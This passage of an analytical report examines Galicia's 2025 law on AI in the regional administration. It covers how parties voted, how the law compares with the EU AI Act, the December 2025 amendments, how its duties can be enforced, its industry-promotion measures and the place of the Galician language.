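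His other objections had hardly changed. He said the law amounted to a regulation for the Xunta's use of AI, which was close to Castro's description. He also objected that it established rights without saying what should happen when someone breached them, that its relationship with AESIA remained inadequate, and that it did too little to build up a Galician AI sector and attract skilled people. Abalde wanted a "true Galician AI", with language resources and training designed for Galicia, and did not think it was enough to give existing platforms a Galician interface.

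The PPdeG had a majority of its own, so the Socialists could not have stopped the law by opposing it. By voting in favour, they could claim credit for the amendments while keeping their criticisms on record. Their vote is therefore weak evidence that they thought the law was good.

### The digital education law of 2026

The PPdeG did not get Socialist support for its next law on AI, a digital education law that Parliament passed on 17 November 2026. Código Cero's *O Parlamento de Galicia aproba a Lei de Educación Dixital* (2026) describes it as the first law in any Spanish region specifically on bringing technology and AI into schools. The law restricts phones and screens by age, regulates AI in schools and recognises a right to disconnect from digital devices, according to La Región's *Aprobada en Galicia la primera ley autonómica que regula la IA* (2026). Vázquez Gago's *La ley que regula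 la IA en las aulas* (2026) reported in June, when the Xunta sent the bill to Parliament, that it would also ban recording lessons and would take effect in 2027.

Only the PPdeG voted for the bill. The BNG and the PSdeG voted against it and Democracia Ourensana abstained, according to Atlántico's *Galicia, primera autonomía en regular la IA en la educación* (2026). Both parties that opposed it had already tried to stop it in September with amendments against the whole text, which the PPdeG rejected, as El Español's *La Ley de Educación Digital de Galicia sigue su tramitación* (2026) reported.

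Román Rodríguez, the regional education minister, defended the law as a stable framework for schools during rapid technological change. He said it had come out of a year's work and 900 contributions, and he favoured a "hybrid model" that used technology without treating it as wholly good or bad. García Comesaña, again speaking for the PPdeG, argued that schools had to educate young people with technology while protecting them from its risks.

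The opposition replied that the Xunta had not held a real dialogue with teachers and families. It also objected that the regional budget contained no costing for the law and that the PPdeG had rejected most of its amendments. The rejected amendments alone cannot explain why the Socialists changed sides, because the PPdeG had also recommended rejecting most of their amendments to the AI law, and they still supported that law.

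## The disputed points tested against the text and the record

The PPdeG told Parliament that the AI bill did more than repeat EU law, while the Socialists thought much of it was repetition. A comparison of the duties mostly supports the PPdeG. But the law now adds less than when it passed, because Parliament removed one of its strongest requirements in December 2025.

### What the law adds to the AI Act

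| Subject | AI Act | Law 2/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | EU database, mainly of high-risk systems | Every system the regional administration designs or uses |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies using certain high-risk systems | Every project until December 2025; no separate duty since |
| Analysis of cost and of organisational, social and environmental impact | No general duty | Every system |
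| Explanation of a decision | Certain high-risk systems, if the person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or basic rights | Every system, whatever the outcome |
| Challenge | Complaint to a supervisory authority about a breach of the Act | Request to the administration to review the result itself |
| Central approval before use | None | Every project |

The Galician inventory differs from the EU database mainly in coverage. A program that sorts letters sent to a ministry may carry too little risk to appear in the EU database, but it belongs in the inventory. Law 2/2025 also amends the region's 2016 transparency law to require a public list of the AI systems and general-purpose models that affect the Xunta's procedures or services, according to the consolidated text on Lex.gal. The details required for each entry are largely the same as those in Article 8.

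The right to ask for an official's involvement is less new, because the General Data Protection Regulation already gives individuals a similar right over significant decisions made solely by automated means. That regulation protects only individuals, but Article 3 of the Galician law counts companies and some groups without legal personality as citizens. A small firm that is refused a subsidy should therefore be able to use the Galician right.

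The articles are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the preamble's statement that the law's principles add no requirements for high-risk systems. For a high-risk system that ranks benefit claims, the law requires three things that the AI Act does not: the agency head's approval, an entry in the regional inventory, and an assessment by the administration of whether the system runs on renewable energy.

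The preamble's assurance makes more sense if it refers to the product. Galicia sets no technical standards that a supplier must meet before putting a high-risk system on the market. Its rules on how the Xunta organises its own use of AI are separate from product standards, and Article 26 of the AI Act expressly allows for other national duties on deployers. In any case, the preamble is not binding, so the articles prevail.

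The model contract clauses in Article 68 are harder to classify. They would require a supplier to explain how its system reached a particular result, as far as current technology allows. A public buyer can normally ask for more than the legal minimum, but a supplier might argue that these clauses add to harmonised EU rules. Only a court could settle the question, probably after consulting the Court of Justice of the EU.

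### What changed in December 2025

Article 48 of Law 5/2025, the region's annual law of fiscal and administrative measures, changed seven articles and one heading of Law 2/2025. The text that the BOE published contains the original wording.

| Provision | April 2025 | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, purpose | A "framework" for AI in the administration, covering its activity | An "organisational framework", covering its administrative activity and public services |
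| Article 4, definitions | Own definitions of performance and of training, validation and test data | Much the same definitions, with references to the AI Act |
| Article 16, prior study | Impact "evaluation" | Impact "analysis", with the same content |
| Article 18, precaution | Applies if an impact evaluation points to harm that is very hard to repair | Applies if an impact analysis does so |
| Article 22, rights | General respect for citizens' rights | Adds the right to good administration in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
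| Article 30, Council | No disability representative | One disability representative |
| Article 41, project report | Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Article 16 analysis instead |
| Title IV, heading | AI systems and general-purpose models | AI systems |

The preamble to Law 5/2025 (BOE, 2026) describes the changes as a new Council seat plus small clarifications of terms and technical points, made for legal certainty. That is fair for most of them. The new heading of Title IV, for instance, makes little difference because the articles under it already dealt with systems.

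That is not a fair description of the change to Article 41. The original article required every project report to assess the effect on fundamental rights, whatever the system's risk level, and high-risk projects had to use the European AI Office's questionnaire. The replacement covers effectiveness, security, resources, cost, and organisational, social and environmental impact. A team designing a heating-grant system might still ask, under social impact, whether the system would wrongly reject people with unusual payslips, but the team no longer has to assess privacy, equality and access to an appeal as rights.

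The EU has postponed the AI Act's own fundamental-rights assessment, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027. Until then, neither law requires the Xunta to carry out such an assessment before it adopts an AI system, so people have lost a check meant to find problems before a system affects anyone. Data protection law partly fills the gap by requiring an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. People's rights and the Galician bans on discrimination remain in place.

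The new version of the same article also makes a smaller gain by listing the Article 16 analysis among the contents of the project report, which the original did not do. Parliament could have required both studies.

The change in Article 18 from "impact evaluation" to "impact analysis" may also matter. The old term could have included a study of fundamental rights, while the new one matches the title of Article 16. If a rights assessment under the AI Act found grave harm, an official could argue that the duty to consider abandoning the system did not apply. That reading would be strained, since Article 18 still covers harm to people. The new Article 1 also raises doubt about whether the law covers a public company's purely commercial use of AI, although Article 3 still includes such companies.

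By contrast, the new Article 22's reference to the EU Charter makes the right to good administration easier to invoke against the Xunta. That right includes being heard, seeing one's file and receiving reasons for decisions, but the Charter's text addresses it to EU institutions.

Tahirí Moreno completed his study before these changes. His view that the law is meant to fill gaps the AI Act leaves in public administration therefore fits the original text better than the current one.

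### Did Madrid force the amendment?

Talks with the central government are a plausible explanation for the changes. When the central government thinks a regional law exceeds the region's powers, it normally has three months to challenge it in the Constitutional Court. The two governments can extend this to nine months by agreeing to negotiate in a bilateral commission. Law 5/2025 is dated 23 December, less than two weeks before nine months from the AI law's publication would have ended. Several of the changes, especially the word "organisational" and the new references to the AI Act, would also address an objection that the law exceeded Galicia's powers.

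The timing proves little, however, because Galicia usually passes its law of fiscal and administrative measures in the last days of December. The preamble to Law 5/2025 attributes some of its other changes, such as those on interim civil servants, to an agreement with the State, but not its changes to the AI law. BOE's *Resolución de 8 de octubre de 2025* (2025) contains an agreement of 25 September 2025 between the two governments, but it concerns Law 5/2024, an earlier law of fiscal and administrative measures.

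The cause is therefore not established. An agreement to negotiate over Law 2/2025 would settle the question. The governments would have had to publish it in both official gazettes to extend the deadline. Even without an agreement, the Xunta could have acted on informal objections or corrected its own drafting.

### Can anyone enforce the duties?

Abalde was right that the law contains no penalties, but people can still enforce some of its duties, especially those that concern a decision about a particular person. If a ministry refuses a grant and cannot give understandable reasons, the applicant can appeal and then go to court, and the court can annul the refusal. The same applies if a machine decided a case that Article 12 reserves for a human.

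Duties owed to the public in general give an applicant weaker grounds for challenging a decision. Under Spain's general rules, a formal defect invalidates a decision only if it prevents the decision from achieving its purpose or leaves the person unable to defend themselves. If the ministry never entered the grant system in the inventory, or never studied its energy use, the omission would rarely have either effect. An applicant who was refused a grant could prove the breach, but the refusal would usually stand.

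Article 26 lets associations demand compliance with the law's principles and rights, so an association could rely on Article 8 to demand information for the transparency portal. Article 26 would not help much with the inventory, because the inventory is in Article 35, which the law's headings place under neither principles nor citizens' rights. Spain's general remedy for official inaction would not help much either, because it applies where an administration owes a specific service to identifiable people.

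The transparency law may offer a better route. Law 5/2025 gives the functions of Galicia's transparency commissioner to the president of the Consello Consultivo, the region's legal advisory council. Someone who asks for the list of AI systems and is refused should be able to complain to the transparency authority, which is outside the technology agency. The AI commissioners, by contrast, cannot order publication.

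To receive compensation under Article 15, a claimant must meet the State rules to which it refers by showing that the public service caused a real loss that can be valued in money. Winning an appeal does not by itself prove such a loss. A family that had to borrow because a system wrongly stopped its benefit might have a claim, but a citizen would not have one just because the Xunta never analysed the system's risks.

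AESIA does not fill the gap, because its powers to inspect and punish come from European rules. An agreement on legal assistance for AESIA confirms this (BOE, 2025). The agency could investigate a breach of the AI Act that also broke Galician law, but not a failure to list a low-risk program in the regional inventory.

Fines are a weak sanction against a government because they mostly move public money from one budget to another. Under Spanish data protection law, the data protection authority does not fine most public bodies, but it can formally find that they broke the law, order them to correct the problem and propose disciplinary action. Galicia could have given an independent body similar powers over its AI rules. The lack of such a body is a more serious weakness than the lack of fines.

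Court decisions would show how much force the law's present duties have. The most useful ruling would annul a decision solely because the administration had breached Law 2/2025, without relying on older rules about data protection or the duty to give reasons.

### Does the law promote AI or promise to?

Title V contains rules that apply immediately, tasks the Xunta has to carry out, and statements of intent. The immediate rules are the smallest group. Article 55 treats every project directly related to AI as part of a strategic sector, which is one requirement for strategic industrial project status. Article 56 gives the AI sector special importance when the Xunta assesses "singular business projects" under its law on business parks. Neither article needs a budget or another decision to take effect. Strategic industrial project status has since become more useful because Law 5/2025 allows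 such projects on some land already covered by other regional plans.

Several other articles impose definite tasks:

- A public investment company must create a fund to take stakes in firms that develop AI systems in Galicia (Article 60).
- The technology agency must draw up a map of those investing in, designing or working with innovative AI in the region (Article 63).
- The agency must prepare the catalogue of contract clauses, with help from the Xunta's legal service and its advisory board on public contracts (Article 68).
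- The Xunta must create start-up programmes and a service that tracks AI technology for companies (Articles 58 and 59).
- Training for unemployed people must include AI (Article 70).

None of these has a deadline, and the law does not set the fund's size, so a fund of €500,000 would satisfy Article 60 as well as one of €50 million. The Xunta can also cite the budget clause in Article 21 to defend a delay, even where the law clearly requires it to create something.

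The remaining promises are looser. The "tax relief" is a duty to promote tax measures, so companies will pay less only if Parliament changes the tax rules. Energy subsidy schemes may award extra points for using AI, "whenever possible". The Xunta may provide test environments for businesses, but must first define their features in a regulation. It must "promote" better supercomputing and "AI factories", which combine a public supercomputer with data, specialists and start-ups.

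García Comesaña had a point that a law should leave the details of support to later rules, because budgets change every year. But the Xunta did not need a law to set up a fund or draw a map, and it had already adopted its 2021 strategy without one. To show that Title V promotes AI, the Xunta would have to identify money or projects that would not have existed without it.

Castro is largely right that subsidised companies owe nothing in return. Article 62 does attach a good-practice condition to research funding, but it does not cover jobs, tax or language. Some measures also require a link with the region, since the fund is for firms that develop AI in Galicia and the planned tax measures are for firms that set up there. However, a company with its headquarters elsewhere could still qualify for the fund, and no article requires it to stay or to repay the money if it leaves.

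The Council's membership also supports much of his criticism. The current Article 30 still has no seat for consumer organisations or town councils, and it does not include the trade union seat that the rapporteurs considered. Ten of the 22 voting members are officials of the Xunta or its agencies, not counting the head of the supercomputing centre.

### Where Galician appears in the law

Article 2 uses a strong verb, "guarantee", in its commitment to Galician, but the article only lists the law's aims, and the operative articles provide almost nothing to achieve this one. The project report does not have to examine how well a system works in Galician. The rules on design, testing and training data do not mention the language, and neither does Article 62 or the rest of Title V.

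The two language seats on the Council are therefore the only specific mechanism, and they carry two of the 22 votes on a body that only gives advice. The older language laws that García Comesaña relied on might not help much if a system accepts Galician but makes more mistakes in it. An applicant could receive every letter in Galician and still have a worse chance of a correct decision than someone who applied in Spanish.

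The agency could fix part of this without changing the law, because Article 68 leaves its list of contract clauses open. It could add a minimum standard of performance in Galician. Published test results for the same tasks in both languages would then show whether the commitment in Article 2 had any practical effect.

### What would show that the Xunta has carried it out

By December 2026 the law had been in force for more than nineteen months. Official publications, budgets and contracts are needed to establish whether the Office is working, whether the Council has met and how many systems are in the inventory, because the legal texts do not record these things. The December 2025 amendment added a member to the Council but does not report on progress. A missing document is stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

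A regulation does not take effect until the Xunta publishes it in the regional gazette. If the gazette contains no regulation on test environments for businesses, the Xunta has not finished regulating them. The same reasoning applies to decisions made entirely by AI, since the Xunta must publish a resolution for each type. The agency must publish the inventory's identifying data on its website. If none are there, it has not met that duty, even if it keeps an internal list.

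Even a published inventory could be incomplete. Checking it for the systems that Corgos described to Parliament would be a better test than counting its entries. Any of those systems that was running when the law took effect, or that the administration has designed or used since, should have an entry.

Other tasks may leave no public record. The law does not require the agency to publish its guide to writing project reports, its protocol for failures or its tools for checking compliance. It also does not require the Council to publish minutes or the commissioners to report how many complaints they receive. If nothing is public, officials may have done the work internally or not at all. The contract clauses are easier to check, because they should appear in the Xunta's published tender documents. The best evidence on the fund would be the investment company's accounts and its first share purchases.

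The law is too new for an absence of court rulings to mean much. People affected by a decision usually have to finish an administrative appeal before going to court, and many may not know that AI played a part.

Article 32 requires the next AI strategy to report the results of earlier strategies against their targets, and to include planned funding and indicators. Those results should answer Abalde's question about what the Xunta had achieved since 2021. Strategies under the new law normally last five years, but the existing one runs to 2030 and the law sets no date for replacing it.
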